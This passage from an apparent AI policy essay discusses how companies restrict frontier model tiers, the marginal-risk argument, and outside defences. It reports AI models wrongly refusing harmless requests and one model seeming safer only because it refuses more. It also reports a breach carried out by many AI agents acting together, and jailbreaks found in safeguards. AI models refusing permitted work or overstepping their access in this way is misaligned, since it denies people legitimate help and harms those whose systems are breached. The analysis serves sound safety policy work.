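Other frameworks from 2025 also covered scaffolding. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took into account the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Google DeepMind aimed, in its Frontier Safety Framework, to give models suitable scaffolding during tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its likely use, and lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk.

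The EU Code therefore comes closest to covering combinations, but it only lists a source of risk and does not require a particular test. Scaffolding usually means software around one model, so a developer could test a scaffolded model thoroughly without ever pairing it with a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

Some legal rules also select models by the amount of computing used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, depends on such thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not. A training threshold applies to each model separately, regardless of how many copies someone later runs together.

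Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. Many OpenAI agents acting together carried out the Hugging Face breach, which is a good reason to add rules about groups of models.

### What a tier adds to existing tools

A block inconveniences every honest user who meets it, but it stops an attacker only if the attacker has no good alternative. The marginal-risk argument therefore holds that a company should restrict a tier only for what it adds to tools people already have. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) define marginal risk as the additional risk compared with existing models and other technology. OpenAI describes a related test in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, under which a risk must be "net new", among other criteria,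 before the company prioritises it.

The conclusions can become outdated quickly. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an assessment that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. That was well before an open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own.

A more basic objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of building a working harpsichord with today's tools, and a company restricts any model that raises this chance by more than 5 percentage points. Ten successive releases each add 2 points. None is restricted, because each is compared with what the novice could do using the previous release, but together they raise the novice's chance from 10% to 30%.

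Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would catch this at the third release, when the total gain reaches 6 points. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly measured help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. The drawback is that a company would keep restricting its models even after equally good open-weight models had appeared, when the restriction no longer protected anyone.

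I think the baseline should depend on which existing tools someone could still withdraw or restrict. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it belongs in the baseline. A company can still add safeguards to its own older tiers, and if it treated those tiers as permanent, it could use each release to justify the next. A competitor's hosted model is harder to classify because the competitor could restrict it, but neither company wants to be the first to add restrictions. OpenAI has said since 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

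Combining models complicates the calculation further because how much each one seems to add depends on the order of release. Suppose restoring an antique clock takes one model that can read the maker's Latin notes and another that can work out the missing gears. The second model released would seem to add the whole ability, since the first added nothing noticeable on its own. A company that looked only at its newest model would restrict the second, although restricting either would have the same effect.

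### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more broadly that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse ordinary ones as well. Email filters and lists of dangerous sites work better, and they work regardless of who wrote the message.

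The same reasoning applies to divided tasks. Fixing a software flaw protects against every combination of models, so the defender doesn't need to find out which tier supplied which part. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so defenders can intervene in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards do belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. One reason, according to *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, is that some outputs are harmful in themselves and developers can prevent them most efficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few such exceptions. They also see an advantage in hosted models, because a company can judge an account's past requests together. That advantage shrinks when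 the requests come from accounts the company can't link.

The choice of tiers still matters because outside defences take time to put in place. This favours temporary restrictions, which a company reviews as defenders prepare and open-weight models improve, over a permanent rule for a named tier.

### What wider restriction costs

Honest users currently turn to lower tiers when a classifier blocks them. If those tiers had equally strict classifiers, these users would get no answer or switch to an open-weight model that no company monitors.

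Lower tiers may also have far more users. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, it blocks 10,000 a day on a model with 10 million daily requests and 100,000 on one with 100 million. The August versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, also had High ratings, so wrongful blocks are no longer a concern only for specialists.

A sensible-looking rule can exclude people doing defensive security work. Anthropic lets people use Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to scan source code for flaws, but scanning a finished program without its source code may trigger a fallback. Companies often don't have the source code for the commercial software they buy. Vetting doesn't always solve this, because Anthropic's help page lists Opus 5.5 as unavailable in the Cyber Verification Program.

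Developers can reduce false refusals, but this sometimes leads to more unsafe answers. In OpenAI's tests of harmless but advanced biology requests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. But on severe requests, Sol gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. These figures cover the models' own refusals, before any outside classifier intervenes.

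A model can also look safer merely because it refuses more often. GPT-6 Luna resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often in general, even when a request is legitimate.

The benefit of restricting another tier depends on how well its safeguards work. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI had more information about the safeguards than an attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

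Being stricter with particular users may be less disruptive than restricting a whole tier, because most customers keep the ordinary model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The company has to notice something suspicious first, so this approach does little against someone who spreads harmless-looking requests over new accounts.

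### Evaluators who could not fully test Fable 5

Strict safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 in June. When safeguards blocked a question in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who didn't check the log could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

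The testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores with and without Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus's help and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which dropped its rank from second to 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects that the classifiers don't block, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

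Other testers had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, a monitoring measure, would have exposed its private questions.

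A score that includes fallback answers is useful to customers, who will get those answers too, but much less useful for deciding which tiers to restrict. To find out whether a group of weaker models matches Fable 5 on a blocked task, testers need Fable 5's own score on that task, which they can't get from the public version. CAISI could test Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off. Vetted independent evaluators would need similar access to measure how much of the gap a combination of weaker models closes.
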